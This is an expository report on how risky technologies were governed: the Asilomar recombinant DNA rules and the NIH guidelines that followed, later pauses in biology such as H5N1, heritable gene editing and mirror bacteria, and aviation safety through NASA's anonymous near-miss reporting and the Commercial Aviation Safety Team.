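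If an accident released a million bacteria of an ordinary strain and one in a hundred survived outside the laboratory, 10,000 would survive. If only one in a hundred million of a weakened strain survived, the expected number would be 0.01, or one survivor in every hundred such accidents. These figures are invented, but they show why the participants hoped weakened strains would improve safety by "many orders of magnitude" and cared so much about testing them. The benefit disappears if the weakened bacteria can find the nutrient they lack elsewhere. Grace reports that the geneticist George Church and his colleagues later found that disabled strains could do this by living on the contents of burst wild *E. coli*.

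The 1974 letter had put Berg's original experiment, for example, among the Type 2 experiments, which were to be deferred. Under the 1975 rules, the conditions for it depended on how well the researcher understood the virus and how much of it he used.

| Version of the SV40 experiment | Bacteria and vector | Laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Whole virus genome, or a segment not yet shown to be harmless | Weakened, with demonstrated limits on growth outside | Moderate risk |
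| Purified segment that demonstrably does not turn cells cancerous | Existing ones | Moderate risk |
| The same purified segment, once safer strains exist | Safer strains | Low risk |
| More than 10 litres of bacteria making a potentially harmful product | Deferred | Deferred |

The first version was allowed again in principle, but in February 1975 scientists were still developing the weakened strains it required. The rule had replaced an open-ended ban with a technical requirement that researchers could meet. Anyone who could show that a segment was harmless could also use it under less strict conditions. Morrow's frog experiment, by contrast, needed only low-risk containment, because cold-blooded animals seemed less likely to carry hidden viruses that infect people.

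The participants agreed that nobody should yet copy DNA from highly dangerous microbes or DNA containing toxin genes. They expected to relax the rules as evidence accumulated, and they called the assignments provisional because little was known about how laboratory bacteria fare outside the lab.

### How dangerous the scientists thought the work was

Berg, whose committee called for the moratorium, told Grace in an interview that its members believed the experiments "probably had little or no risk", but that none of them would have put the risk at zero. Baltimore remembered reasoning the same way about SV40 in 1971. The committee judged that a small chance of a very large harm justified a short delay. It did not predict a catastrophe, so the moratorium was not a failed prediction, whatever later research showed about the hazard.

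Whether the moratorium was justified depends on how small the chance of a serious accident was. A one-in-a-million chance of an accident that kills a million people amounts to one expected death, which might justify waiting seven months for better information. Mertz gave up recombinant DNA work and said she would not want to be responsible for even a one in 10³⁰ chance of killing a million people. At those odds the expected loss is far too small to matter, and a rule that forbids every such risk would forbid nearly all research. The committee never stated a probability, so nobody could say how low the risk had to be before work could resume. The scale of containment avoided this problem because scientists could use it to rank experiments without agreeing on the absolute risk of any of them.

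Grace doubts that the precautions would have been enough if the worst fears had been correct. Suppose a dangerous organism escapes once a month, and better procedures halve the rate. The procedures prevent half the harm if the organism causes stomach aches, but they only delay the end by about a month if a single escape would destroy civilisation. Grace also finds it unclear whether the participants would have stopped a large part of their field had the evidence looked worse, since many of them wanted to resume their experiments and avoid outside regulation. The successful pause is weak evidence that they would have, because it required them to give up much less than a permanent halt would have.

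### What the conference left out

At the opening session, Baltimore announced that the participants would not discuss biological weapons or human genetic engineering. The historian Charles Weiner wrote that the conference dealt with "the means, not the ends" (quoted in GMWatch, 2025). *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*, a study of the German and American debates, shows that the press was already discussing human genetic engineering widely by 1973.

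Berg and Baltimore defended the narrow agenda. They argued that the scientists had no control over germ warfare, felt unqualified to settle ethical questions for everyone else, and had only a few days to decide about experiments that people were waiting to do. Both men believe the meeting succeeded because it kept to scientific questions. They are probably right that a debate about the ethics of altering human genes would not have produced an agreed text in four days.

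The exclusion of weapons is harder to defend, because the harm was physical and within the participants' expertise. One of the conference's working groups thought that military use was perhaps the greatest hazard of altered microbes and called for a treaty to ban it. After the Soviet Union collapsed, it emerged that its weapons scientists had used recombinant DNA. The participants could have put more public pressure on governments, although a secret state programme would probably have ignored guidelines from Asilomar. Baltimore did write to the American arms control agency after the conference to ask whether the existing treaty on biological weapons covered the new techniques.

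Critics also object to who made the decisions. Most of the scientists came from fields that would benefit from the research, few came from public health, and nobody represented environmental groups. Commercial interests were also more involved than the agenda suggested. Yi notes that Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the pause, and that Berg knew about the effort, although he had reservations about patenting academic work. Journalists attended, which partly answers this criticism because the public could learn what the scientists said. But neither the reporters nor the people living near the laboratories had a say in the result.

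In *Taking responsibility*, an essay in *Science* for the conference's fiftieth anniversary, Hurlbut (2025) argues that Asilomar's main legacy is its model of scientific self-regulation, not its rules. In this model, scientists take responsibility for governing themselves and expect the public's trust in return. Hurlbut accepts that this can protect scientists' autonomy for a while, but contends that in the long run it "has engendered reactive distrust" (quoted by the Center for Genetics and Society). Berg, by contrast, believed that scientists won the public's trust by drawing attention to the risks of their own work. The two claims concern different periods and could both be true. Hurlbut's is harder to test, because people who distrust biotechnology may be reacting to the companies that sell it as much as to the scientists who met in 1975.

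There is good evidence that the scientists wanted to prevent legislation. Brenner warned repeatedly at the conference that the government would step in if they did nothing. Singer wrote in 1976 that "we are all trying to stop any interest in legislation", which she thought would be inflexible. Boyer considered the whole attempt self-serving. Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026) describes the scientists as performing responsibility by declaring their restraint in public before anyone could impose it on them.

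A precaution can be useful even when its motive is self-interested. The participants accepted limits on their own research. Watson, who opposed the rules, complained that he had to wait about two years to do the experiments he wanted, much longer than the moratorium lasted. The threat of legislation may well have made the rules stricter, since weak ones would not have persuaded Congress not to legislate. Guidelines also had the advantage that scientists could relax them as evidence came in more easily than legislators could amend a statute. But the people who would decide when to relax the rules had an interest in relaxing them, and guidelines without legal force could not stop anyone determined to ignore them. NIH partly addressed the lack of enforcement in June 1976, when it issued guidelines based on the Asilomar scheme and made following them a condition of its grants.

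## Recombinant DNA rules after Asilomar and later pauses in biology

NIH took sixteen months to turn the Asilomar statement into guidelines, which its director, Donald Fredrickson, issued on 23 June 1976. By then, less than two years after the first request for restraint, the voluntary agreements "were losing their hold on the scientists", as Fredrickson recalled in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*. He did not wait for an environmental impact statement, which could have taken years, although he knew that critics might sue over the omission.

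### The 1976 guidelines

Because nobody could measure the hazards, the guidelines set containment high at first and allowed reductions only when substantial new information justified them. The guidelines were stricter than the Asilomar recommendations, according to *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research*, a notice in the Federal Register.

The guidelines used two containment scales, which *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (Singer, 1977) explained for other researchers. Physical containment had four levels, P1 to P4, which roughly matched those agreed at Asilomar. Biological containment ran from EK1 to EK3 and applied to K-12, the laboratory strain of *E. coli* that most researchers used. EK1 meant ordinary K-12 with vectors that rarely move to other bacteria. At EK2, no more than about one in 100 million copies of the inserted DNA could survive outside special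 laboratory conditions. EK3 set the same limit but required tests in animals, including humans or other primates, to confirm it.

Each experiment needed a level on both scales. The requirements were strictest for DNA from our closest relatives, because it might contain genes or hidden viruses that could affect people.

| Source of the DNA, copied as a mixture of fragments | Containment |
|---|---|
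| Primates | P3 with EK3, or P4 with EK2 |
| Other mammals and birds | P3 with EK2 |
| Cold-blooded vertebrates | P2 with EK2 |
| Plants | P2 with EK1 |
| Harmless bacteria that swap genes with *E. coli* in nature | P1 with EK1 |

A mixture might include a harmful gene that nobody knew about. A researcher who could show that a fragment was 99 percent pure and free of harmful genes could therefore drop one level on either scale. For bird DNA, this meant P2 with EK2 or P3 with EK1.

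Some of the experiments that the guidelines permitted were difficult to do in practice. By January 1977 nobody had submitted an EK3 system for approval, so scientists could copy mixed primate DNA only in the few P4 facilities. The guidelines banned work with the genes for very potent toxins, as Asilomar had, and also temporarily banned the release of altered organisms into the environment.

Applicants for NIH grants had to estimate the hazard and describe their precautions, and a committee at their institution had to certify the facilities. NIH's reviewers checked the applicant's judgement along with the science. By January 1977, the National Science Foundation, NASA, the Department of Defense and the federal energy research agency had said they would apply the same rules to their grantees.

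Companies that paid for their own research had no grants to lose, but most chose to comply with the guidelines, according to Johnson (1982), *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, a briefing for Congress. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* probably overstates the government's role when it claims that federal agencies compelled private laboratories to follow them. Johnson still described industry's compliance as voluntary in 1982, and Fredrickson wrote only that agencies were exploring how far their existing powers reached.

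Compliance was hard to verify even in universities. Chira's *Red Tape and DNA* describes how Charles Thomas, a Harvard researcher, was accused of doing work that required a higher containment level than his laboratory's. The matter came to light only when a local citizen complained to NIH. Investigators concluded that Thomas had essentially followed the guidelines but had not obtained NIH's approval.

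### The dispute in Cambridge, Massachusetts

On the day NIH issued its guidelines, the Cambridge city council held a hearing on Harvard's plan to build a laboratory for the riskier experiments. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who loathed Harvard, warned that something might crawl out of the laboratory, "such as a Frankenstein". Two weeks later the council voted 5 to 4 for a three-month moratorium on work at the P3 and P4 containment levels, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion* (1976). The activist group objected that the moratorium still allowed experiments at lower levels, which it said might be just as dangerous and had fewer barriers around them. Harvard and MIT complied, and the council extended the moratorium until February 1977.

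The council then handed the question to a board of residents. Its members included a nun who worked as a nurse, a clerk at a typewriter ribbon company, a physician and a scholar of urban development, none of whom had done biological research, according to a June 2026 retrospective in Cambridge Day. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God's Law’* reports that the board heard 75 hours of testimony, deliberated for another 25 and decided unanimously that the work could go ahead under rules slightly stricter than NIH's.

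The council voted 9 to 0, with Vellucci in favour, to turn nearly all of their advice into law. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) applied the NIH guidelines to every recombinant DNA experiment in the city, whoever paid for it. Violators faced a fine of $200 a day and possible closure. The ordinance banned experiments that needed stricter containment than P3 with EK2 and required institutions to try to detect laboratory bacteria surviving in their workers. If NIH later lowered the containment required for an experiment, a city committee had to approve the change before a Cambridge laboratory could adopt it.

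The board's verdict weakens the complaint that Asilomar's scientists had written rules to suit themselves, because people with no career at stake considered the evidence for months and arrived at almost the same rules. But the board still depended on scientists for most of its information, and Cambridge Day reports that the supporters of the research had the more polished case.

Less than eight months after the guidelines appeared, Cambridge had closed the gap for private companies within its borders. Harvard researchers believed the moratorium had kept them from making a discovery that a University of California team made in the spring of 1977. The ordinance does not seem to have driven the industry away. In 1980 the council revived the board to consider commercial manufacture (McKibben, 1980, *City Committee Will Study Manufacture Using DNA*), and the city later adopted stricter rules for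 companies than for universities. Biogen opened a laboratory there in 1983, and 130 biotechnology companies now hold permits. Sam Lipson, who chairs the city's biosafety committee, says the oversight was part of the appeal. His claim is hard to test because Harvard and MIT would have attracted companies anyway.

### Why Congress passed no law

In the late 1970s, members of Congress introduced twelve bills to regulate recombinant DNA research. The proposals ranged from licences for laboratories to a total moratorium pending a risk assessment. Two major bills, S. 1217 in the Senate and H.R. 11192 in the House, got through committee, but neither reached a floor vote.

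Supporters of a federal law disagreed about whether it should override stricter local rules. Harvard, still angry about Cambridge, lobbied hard for an override and helped organise a group called Friends of DNA, which sent a newsletter to about 75 universities. Senator Edward Kennedy, who sponsored the Senate bill, wanted cities to keep their powers. Meanwhile, scientists were telling Congress that they had at first exaggerated the danger, and legislators lost interest. In 1980 Senator Adlai Stevenson proposed only that companies and others outside the guidelines notify the government of their work, but Congress did not act on that either.

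### How NIH loosened the rules

Fredrickson thought the guidelines clearly needed revision within six months. They called for a review at least once a year but included no procedure for changing them, and they stayed "practically frozen" for two and a half years. British scientists had avoided part of this problem by agreeing on minimum rules and letting them develop case by case.

The revision required hearings, a complete rewrite and approval from Fredrickson's superiors, while opponents fought the research in court. In May 1977 one lawsuit sought to stop all recombinant DNA work and another sought to block an experiment designed to measure the risk. In March 1978 a judge refused to stop that experiment.

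| Date | Main change |
|---|---|
| January 1979 | Many experiments exempt; less containment for others; a procedure for future changes |
| January 1980 | Less physical containment for many K-12 experiments, often with notice only to a local committee |
| November 1980 | Further reductions in physical containment |
| July 1981 | K-12 research exempt |
| April 1982 | Guidelines still mandatory for institutions with NIH funding; prior review for certain experiments |

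Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin at NIH ran the disputed experiment. They put the DNA of polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in mice, into *E. coli* and tested whether the bacteria could infect mice. The bacteria were far less infectious than the virus itself. The results were reassuring, but Rowe and Martin published them in 1979, after the first relaxation of the rules had taken effect. NIH did not propose a wider programme of risk assessment until April of that year.

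The dates partly support the accusation by Jonathan King, an MIT biologist, that NIH weakened the rules without scientific criteria. NIH had relied mainly on the work's safe record so far and on specialists in infectious disease, who thought it very unlikely that K-12 could become an epidemic germ. Those were reasonable grounds for a first step, but they rested more on expert judgement than on measurement.

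### Did the precautions work, or was the hazard overestimated?

No public-health harm followed. The National Library of Medicine reports that three decades of research had not accidentally produced a new epidemic germ, and after five decades Cambridge Day reported no known public-health crisis anywhere. The absence of harm up to 1979 doesn't show whether containment worked or the experiments were harmless, since either would explain it.

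The years after 1981 are more informative because NIH had removed most of the precautions by then. About 80 percent of studies used K-12, and many more laboratories adopted the technique after the exemption. If containment had been preventing outbreaks, some should have appeared once it was gone. Grace adds that DNA moves between species in nature more than anyone at Asilomar knew. The weakened strains also proved hardier than intended, and the lack of consequences suggests that there was little to contain. Scientists overestimated the hazard of ordinary work with K-12.

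This conclusion does not extend to every experiment the guidelines covered. Scientists relaxed the rules first where they expected the least danger, and they remained cautious about toxin genes and dangerous germs. The good record of K-12 is therefore weak evidence about what would have happened if laboratories had handled those genes and germs freely.

Even a long record without accidents does not rule out rare disasters. If *n* independent experiments cause no harm, the 95 percent upper limit on the chance of harm per experiment is about 3/*n*. After 300 harmless experiments the chance could still be 1 in 100, and after three million it could be 1 in a million. Berg's committee worried about unlikely but very large harms, which take the longest to rule out this way.

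Scientists still disagree about whether their predecessors should have known better in 1975. Fredrickson's account suggests that they could have. He wrote that the molecular biologists who drew up the rules would surely have brought in experts from other disciplines, especially infectious disease, if given another chance. If he is right, some of the knowledge that justified relaxing the rules was available before NIH wrote them, but in a field that few of the molecular biologists knew.

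A precaution that proves unnecessary can still have been sensible if it is easy to remove. Suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance that a type of experiment is dangerous, that it would then do 5,000 units of harm, and that restrictions would prevent all of it. On average, the restrictions prevent 50 units of harm. If they do 10 units of harm a year themselves and are lifted after three years, once scientists have shown that the work is safe, they do 30 in total and are worthwhile. If they stay for thirty years, they do 300 and are not. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why it mattered that NIH could loosen its rules, and why the lack of a procedure for doing so in 1976 was a serious fault. The parties to the Montreal Protocol used a similar power to tighten their limits.

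People who find the rules inconvenient may loosen them too readily. King complained that the restrictions were only ever going "down". The 1978 revision offered some protection, because NIH had to publish each proposal at least 30 days before an open meeting, and the advisory committee gained fourteen members, six of them from outside biology. In 1981 David Baltimore, one of Asilomar's organisers, and Allan Campbell proposed turning the guidelines into a voluntary code with no penalties. The committee eventually voted 17 to 3 for a version that loosened the rules a great deal but kept them mandatory for institutions with NIH funding.

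### Can scientists repeat the pause?

Biologists have since asked one another to hold back on at least three other kinds of work.

| Work | Trigger | Scope | Duration | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H5N1 bird flu, 2012 | Two teams had made strains that spread between ferrets through the air | Making the virus more transmissible in mammals, and studies of the new strains | Planned for 60 days; lasted about a year | No known breach; research resumed under new funding reviews |
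| Heritable gene editing, from 2015 | New tools made it practical to edit human embryos | Pregnancies from edited embryos | Open-ended | One scientist announced the birth of edited twins in 2018 |
| Mirror bacteria, from 2024 | An analysis of what such organisms could do | Creating living mirror bacteria | Open-ended | Little to test yet, because nobody knew how to make one |

The influenza pause most resembles the one in 1974. Thirty-nine researchers agreed to it, including the heads of the two laboratories, Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin. As in 1974, the field was small and depended on public money, and researchers were asked to wait only a short time. But the experiments that had caused the alarm were already finished, and journals published both studies in full during the pause. The delay gave governments time to write rules for funding such work, but it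 did not settle whether anyone should do it. In October 2014 the American government stopped funding a wider set of experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS. It lifted this second pause in December 2017.

Unlike the 1974 pause, calls for restraint on heritable gene editing were defied. In March 2015 a group that included Berg and Baltimore urged scientists not to attempt heritable changes in people, and that December an international summit in Washington called it irresponsible to proceed before the safety questions were resolved and society broadly agreed. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a researcher in Shenzhen, announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited. A Chinese court later sentenced him to three years in prison.

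The fear of exposure had probably deterred violations in 1974, but He Jiankui revealed his own, apparently expecting acclaim. Several foreign scientists had known of his plans but had not made them public, and Baltimore called the episode a failure of self-regulation. Most of the field held back. *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* (Cobb, 2025) reports that heritable genome editing is illegal in most countries and that scientists at later summits, most recently in 2023, continued to oppose it. One breach harms few people if it affects only the children concerned, but the same rate of compliance would be far too low for an organism that could spread by itself.

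A mirror bacterium would be such an organism. Many of the molecules in living things can be left-handed or right-handed, and all known life uses the same set. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite set. Immune systems recognise germs largely by the shapes of their molecules, so they might fail to detect it. In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had themselves worked towards mirror cells, warned in *Science* that nobody should make one unless strong evidence showed that it would be safe. They did not object to research on individual mirror molecules, which might be useful as medicines.

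They made this request unusually early, since they thought that building a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away. Few people therefore have jobs or investments that depend on it. Cobb argues that a technology should be debated before it becomes a commercial reality, and he thinks it is too late for that with AI. But scientists also give up little by holding back this early, so the small number of objections so far is weak evidence of how they will behave when they can build the organism. In June 2026 Cambridge Day still listed mirror life among the modern parallels to the city's debate of fifty years earlier.

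### The anniversary meeting of 2025

In February 2025 about 300 people from six continents met at Asilomar to discuss the future of biotechnology. The organisers, the historian Luis Campos and the synthetic biologist Drew Endy, invited many of the groups missing from the 1975 meeting, such as social scientists, activists, Indigenous people and researchers from China and the Global South. A fifth of the participants were young researchers.

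Unlike the scientists of 1975, who approved a single statement, the participants could not agree even on one position for each of the meeting's five themes. They drafted nearly 30 texts, debated them online for weeks and published 27 as "entreaties", a word chosen so that people could sign without accepting every detail. Each needed support from only 10 percent of attendees, or about 30 people. The entreaty on mirror life stated that such organisms are not inevitable, and two on reviving extinct animals only set out the arguments on both sides.

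The comparison is a little unfair to the later meeting, which had no pause to end or deadline to meet. Inviting a wider range of people also addressed a fair criticism of the original conference, although it brought in disagreements about profit, ownership and power that no laboratory rule could settle. Even so, participants said little about some of the most contentious research. Hardly anyone discussed gain-of-function work, though the organisers had explicitly raised it, and nobody debated heritable gene editing.

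## Near-miss reporting and accident forecasting in aviation

Unlike the biologists at Asilomar, who had no accidents to study, the early regulators of aviation studied accidents almost exclusively. On 30 June 1956 a TWA airliner and a United airliner collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people aboard. Both were flying outside the airspace that controllers managed, so the crews had to spot each other by eye. Two years later Congress created the Federal Aviation Agency, now the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and gave it authority over the country's airspace.

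Separating accident investigation from regulation took longer. Before 1958 the Civil Aeronautics Board both wrote safety rules and investigated crashes, so its investigators might have to find fault with their own employer's rules. The 1958 law gave the job of writing rules to the new agency, and in 1967 Congress gave investigations to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The NTSB was at first part of the Department of Transportation, as the FAA was, and became fully independent only in 1975.

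At the hearings on the 1958 law, people had also raised the need for a national system to collect incident reports, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. The country got one only after another crash involving TWA and United.

### TWA Flight 514

On 1 December 1974 TWA Flight 514, a Boeing 727, was descending through cloud towards Dulles airport, having been diverted there because strong crosswinds had stopped landings at Washington National. The controller cleared the crew for the approach while they were still 44 nautical miles from the airport, without giving them a minimum altitude. The captain took the clearance to mean that he could descend immediately to 1,800 feet.

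The National Transportation Safety Board's *Aircraft Accident Report Trans World Airlines, 727-231, Berryville, Virginia* (1975) describes how the pilots' chart contributed to the crash. The chart's map of the approach gave a minimum altitude of 3,400 feet for one route across the area, but its side view covered only the last part of the approach, where 1,800 feet was safe. The captain noticed the higher figure, but the crew decided that the controller's clearance allowed them to go lower. The aircraft hit Mount Weather at about 1,670 feet, 25 nautical miles from Dulles, and all 92 people aboard died.

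About six weeks before TWA Flight 514 crashed, another crew misread the same approach in the same way. They levelled off at 1,800 feet, landed safely and realised their mistake only when they went over the chart afterwards. The NTSB's report does not name their airline, but NASA (2021) identifies it as United. Luck may explain the different outcomes. An aircraft holding exactly 1,800 feet would have cleared the crash site by about 130 feet, but Flight 514's first officer let his aircraft sink slightly lower in the turbulence.

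United learned of the near miss through a programme it had started in January 1974, which let pilots report problems anonymously and promised not to punish them. A company representative contacted the FAA's control tower at Dulles and afterwards believed that controllers would in future give this clearance closer to the airport and monitor the flights on radar when they had time. The company also asked several pilots to read the chart, and all of them read it correctly. United therefore saw no need to recommend a change to the FAA. It sent its own crews a notice warning them not to descend to the final altitude without checking the other minimums on the chart.

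United's pilots and the FAA's tower had both heard about the problem, but no other airline's pilots received the warning. United's reasoning was sensible for a company looking at a single event, because a mistake that other pilots have not repeated looks like one crew's error.

The FAA had more evidence than United did. The Air Force had questioned the rules on altitude in approach clearances in 1967. In July 1970 TWA itself wrote to the FAA that the confusion was potentially disastrous. That December the FAA cautioned its controllers in an internal notice, which it cancelled six months later. After the crash, FAA witnesses testified that they had not known pilots might misunderstand the clearance. The National Transportation Safety Board rejected this and found that the agency had been "not responsive to the long standing, expressed needs and concerns" of air traffic control users.

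The lead time was about seven years, counting from the Air Force's query. United's notice might well have saved Flight 514, because it described the mistake the crew was about to make, although the crew had already seen the figure of 3,400 feet and explained it away. But earlier that morning the pilot of another airliner, given a similar clearance, asked the controller for a safe altitude and landed without trouble. A pilot who had read about the near miss would have had good reason to ask.

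### How the Aviation Safety Reporting System works

Witnesses told the NTSB that pilots and controllers kept quiet about unsafe conditions because they feared punishment. The FAA started its own reporting programme in May 1975, but anyone who reported a mistake was admitting it to the agency that could suspend their licence. In April 1976 the reports began going to NASA instead, under the name Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). NASA has expertise in aviation but does not regulate it. AOPA, an association of pilots and aircraft owners, describes the arrangement as a buffer between the people who report safety lapses and those who police aviation. The FAA still helps pay for the system.

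Pilots, controllers, mechanics, cabin crew and others can send NASA a report online or by post. Two analysts read each one within five working days. If they find a hazard that needs attention, they send an alert, without names, to an organisation that can fix it, such as an airport or an FAA office. They combine reports about the same event and select some for closer study. They may also telephone the reporter to clarify a detail.

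The analysts need a name and address to make that call, so the reporter writes them on a strip at the top of the form. When the analysis is finished, NASA returns the strip to the reporter as proof of filing, removes the identifying details from its records and destroys the original report. NASA then has no name to disclose, and it says it has never revealed a reporter's identity.

The returned strip is valuable because the FAA offers limited immunity to people who report. The FAA may still find that a reporter broke a rule, but it will not fine the person or suspend their licence if all of these conditions hold:

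- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident, or evidence that the person is unqualified or incompetent.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- The person reported it within ten days of the violation, or of the date when they knew or should have known about it.

A pilot who ignores a rule on purpose gets no protection, so the FAA keeps most of its power to deter. It gives up penalties for honest mistakes that did no damage, and in return learns about errors, most of which it would never have discovered.

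ASRS received about 400 reports a month at first and 8,841 a month in 2023. By the end of 2023 it had received 2,068,784 reports and issued 7,436 alerts, about one for every 278 reports. NASA cannot order anyone to act on an alert. In one case from 2023, the charts used by pilots and by controllers showed different directions for aircraft circling while they waited near a radio beacon called Gipper, so a pilot following one chart could have turned the opposite way from the one the controller expected. After an alert from ASRS, the FAA confirmed the discrepancy, told the Chicago control centre, and said it should have the charts corrected by October. As with Flight 514, pilots and controllers were working from different assumptions, but this time the FAA dealt with the problem before it caused a crash.

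Britain set up a similar system in 1982, Canada in 1985 and Brazil in 1997.

### The limits of voluntary reports

ASRS reports can show that a hazard exists, but not how common it is. An encyclopaedia entry, *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*, notes that the reports are not a statistically valid sample, though people have often treated them as one. Suppose 1,000 crews make a mistake one year and 10 percent report it, and the next year 800 crews make it and 20 percent report it. Reports rise from 100 to 160 although the mistake has become rarer. Actual reports rose by 62 percent between 2020 and 2023, but much of the increase presumably came from the return of air traffic after the pandemic.

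The incentives also affect which mistakes people report. Immunity is most useful to a pilot who thinks a controller has noticed the error, so NASA may receive fewer reports of mistakes that nobody else saw. And people cannot report a hazard they have not recognised. The United crew in 1974 did not realise anything was wrong until they reviewed the approach after landing.

### Forecasting accidents from the growth of traffic

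Near-miss reports warn of particular hazards. In the 1990s Boeing warned more generally that the total number of crashes would rise with traffic. Earl Weener, a chief engineer at Boeing, reported in *Action Must Be Taken to Further Reduce the Current Accident Rate* (1992) that airlines worldwide had been losing about 1.5 jets per million flights for 15 years. He was counting hull losses, which are accidents that destroy an aircraft or damage it beyond economic repair. Nearly 90 percent of fatal accidents are hull losses.

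The forecast needs only one multiplication:

accidents per year = accidents per million flights × millions of flights per year

Suppose, for illustration, that airlines make 16 million flights a year and traffic grows by 4 percent annually. The accident rate is the one Weener gave.

| Years from start | Flights per year, millions | Accidents per year at 1.5 per million | Rate that would hold accidents at 24 a year |
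|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.0 | 24 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 23.7 | 36 | 1.0 |
| 20 | 35.1 | 53 | 0.7 |

If the number of flights more than doubles over twenty years and each flight stays exactly as safe, airliner losses rise from 24 a year to about one a week. The accident rate would have to fall by more than half over that period to keep the number of accidents the same. If the rate fell by 80 percent within the first ten years, there would be about 7 accidents in the tenth year.

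Boeing made similar projections. TIME's *Our Regularly Scheduled Crash* reported one that fatal hull losses would reach 20 to 25 a year by 2005, up from about 13 a year in the 1980s. The White House Commission on Aviation Safety and Security's *Final Report to President Clinton* (1997) cited a later projection that an airliner would crash somewhere "almost weekly" by 2015 unless the global accident rate fell. GAO's *Aviation Safety* (2000), from the office that audits federal programmes for Congress, applied the same reasoning to the United States. It estimated that fatal commercial aviation accidents could rise from 6 a year in the mid-1990s to 9 a year by 2007.

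Flightglobal's *Airline Safety & Losses* (2016) lists eight fatal airline accidents worldwide in 2015. Boeing's projection described what would happen if the accident rate stayed the same, and was meant to persuade people to bring the rate down, so the 2015 figure does not refute it.

The forecast was a warning about public confidence as much as about danger to each passenger. A passenger's risk depends on the accident rate, but people who follow the news notice the number of crashes. Weener expected the public to see a rising number of crashes as a sign that flying was getting less safe, even if the accident rate was falling.

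### The 1997 target

Crashes as well as forecasts led to the American programme. In the 30 months to January 1997, American airlines had 13 major fatal accidents, in which 841 people died. ValuJet Flight 592 crashed in the Florida Everglades in May 1996, and TWA Flight 800 exploded off Long Island that July. Eight days after the TWA explosion, President Clinton set up the White House Commission, led by Vice President Al Gore. In February 1997 it called for an 80 percent cut in the fatal accident rate within ten years. *Safer Skies* (Duke, 2003) gives the baseline as the rate in 1994 to 1996.

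The Secretary of Transportation had earlier declared a goal of zero accidents, but the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette (2007) reports that the Commission considered an 80 percent reduction more realistic. Many people scoffed at even the lower goal. AviationPros' *U.S. on Pace to Cut Accidents by 80%* (2006) notes that the American accident rate had been low but flat for two decades, and that there was little agreement about what to do first or who should pay.

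### How the Commercial Aviation Safety Team chose its measures

Government and industry formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) in 1997 to meet the target. Its members included airlines, aircraft and engine manufacturers, pilots' and controllers' unions, the FAA, NASA and the Department of Defense. It had one chair from government and one from industry. Participation was voluntary, but each organisation sent officials senior enough to commit it to specific actions, and the other members expected it to follow through.

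Robert Matthews, an FAA analyst who took part in the work, described CAST's method in an article for the Flight Safety Foundation (2007). CAST began with the kinds of accident that killed the most people. One was "controlled flight into terrain", in which a crew flies a working aircraft into the ground, as on Flight 514. A team of analysts set out the sequence of events in ten well-documented accidents of this kind and looked for points where something could have prevented the crash. They proposed 106 possible measures and scored how effective each was likely to be.

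Another team then judged whether each measure was practical, considering the technology, cost, effect on operations, time needed, likelihood of a long regulatory process and public acceptance. They reduced the 106 ideas to eight projects, with a plan for who would do what, by when and at what cost. CAST repeated the process for accidents during landing, loss of control in flight, turbulence and collisions on runways. The five studies produced 642 possible measures in all. By October 2007 CAST had adopted 65 projects and completed 40 of them.

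To compare projects, a permanent group of data analysts scored the severity of every past accident and estimated how much each project would have reduced the risk of that accident. Suppose there were three accidents with severities of 1.0, 0.5 and 0.1, for a total of 1.6. A new cockpit warning would have cut the risk of the first by 60 percent and the second by 20 percent, without affecting the third. It would remove 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7 units of severity, or 44 percent of the total. If only half the airlines installed it, the reduction would be 22 percent.

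The analysts could then compare that benefit with the cost. If installing the warning at every airline costs $70 million, each unit of severity costs $100 million to remove. A training course that removes only 0.3 units for $12 million costs $40 million per unit, so it is better value, although it prevents less harm. These numbers are invented, but CAST did require a good "return on safety" before it committed money. It estimated that its plan would cost $540 million over 13 years.

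This method is backward-looking because it ranks measures by the past accidents they would have prevented. GAO warned in 2000 that past causes might not predict future accidents as the industry changed. The 737 MAX crashes and the 2025 collision over Washington were later failures of the wider safety system. CAST's analysts began using incident data to find risks before they led to accidents, starting with the team that studied runways. They now draw partly on voluntary reports, and ASRS staff take part in CAST's meetings.

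### How much credit CAST deserves

Sources give at least three figures for the safety improvement in CAST's first decade, and they measure different things. CAST is often said to have cut the risk of dying on an American airliner by 83 percent.

| Reduction | What it measures | Period |
|---|---|---|
| 65 percent | Fatal airline accidents per departure, comparing three-year averages | Decade to September 2007 |
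| 73 percent | Share of past fatality risk that CAST estimated its measures had removed | To September 2007 |
| 83 percent | Fatality risk in American commercial aviation | 1998 to 2008 |

Even the lowest figure missed the Commission's target. Purser (2007) describes the decline as a fall from one fatal accident per 2 million departures to one per 4.5 million. Those rounded numbers imply a reduction of only about 56 percent, so the 65 percent figure is probably less exact than it looks.

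The 73 percent figure is an estimate from the scoring method, so it depends on experts' judgements about the effectiveness of measures they had helped choose. The FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* attributes the 83 percent figure to CAST's work "along with new aircraft, regulations, and other activities". *CAST Safety Enhancements Plan*, from the online aviation safety library SKYbrary, attributes it to CAST's measures alone.

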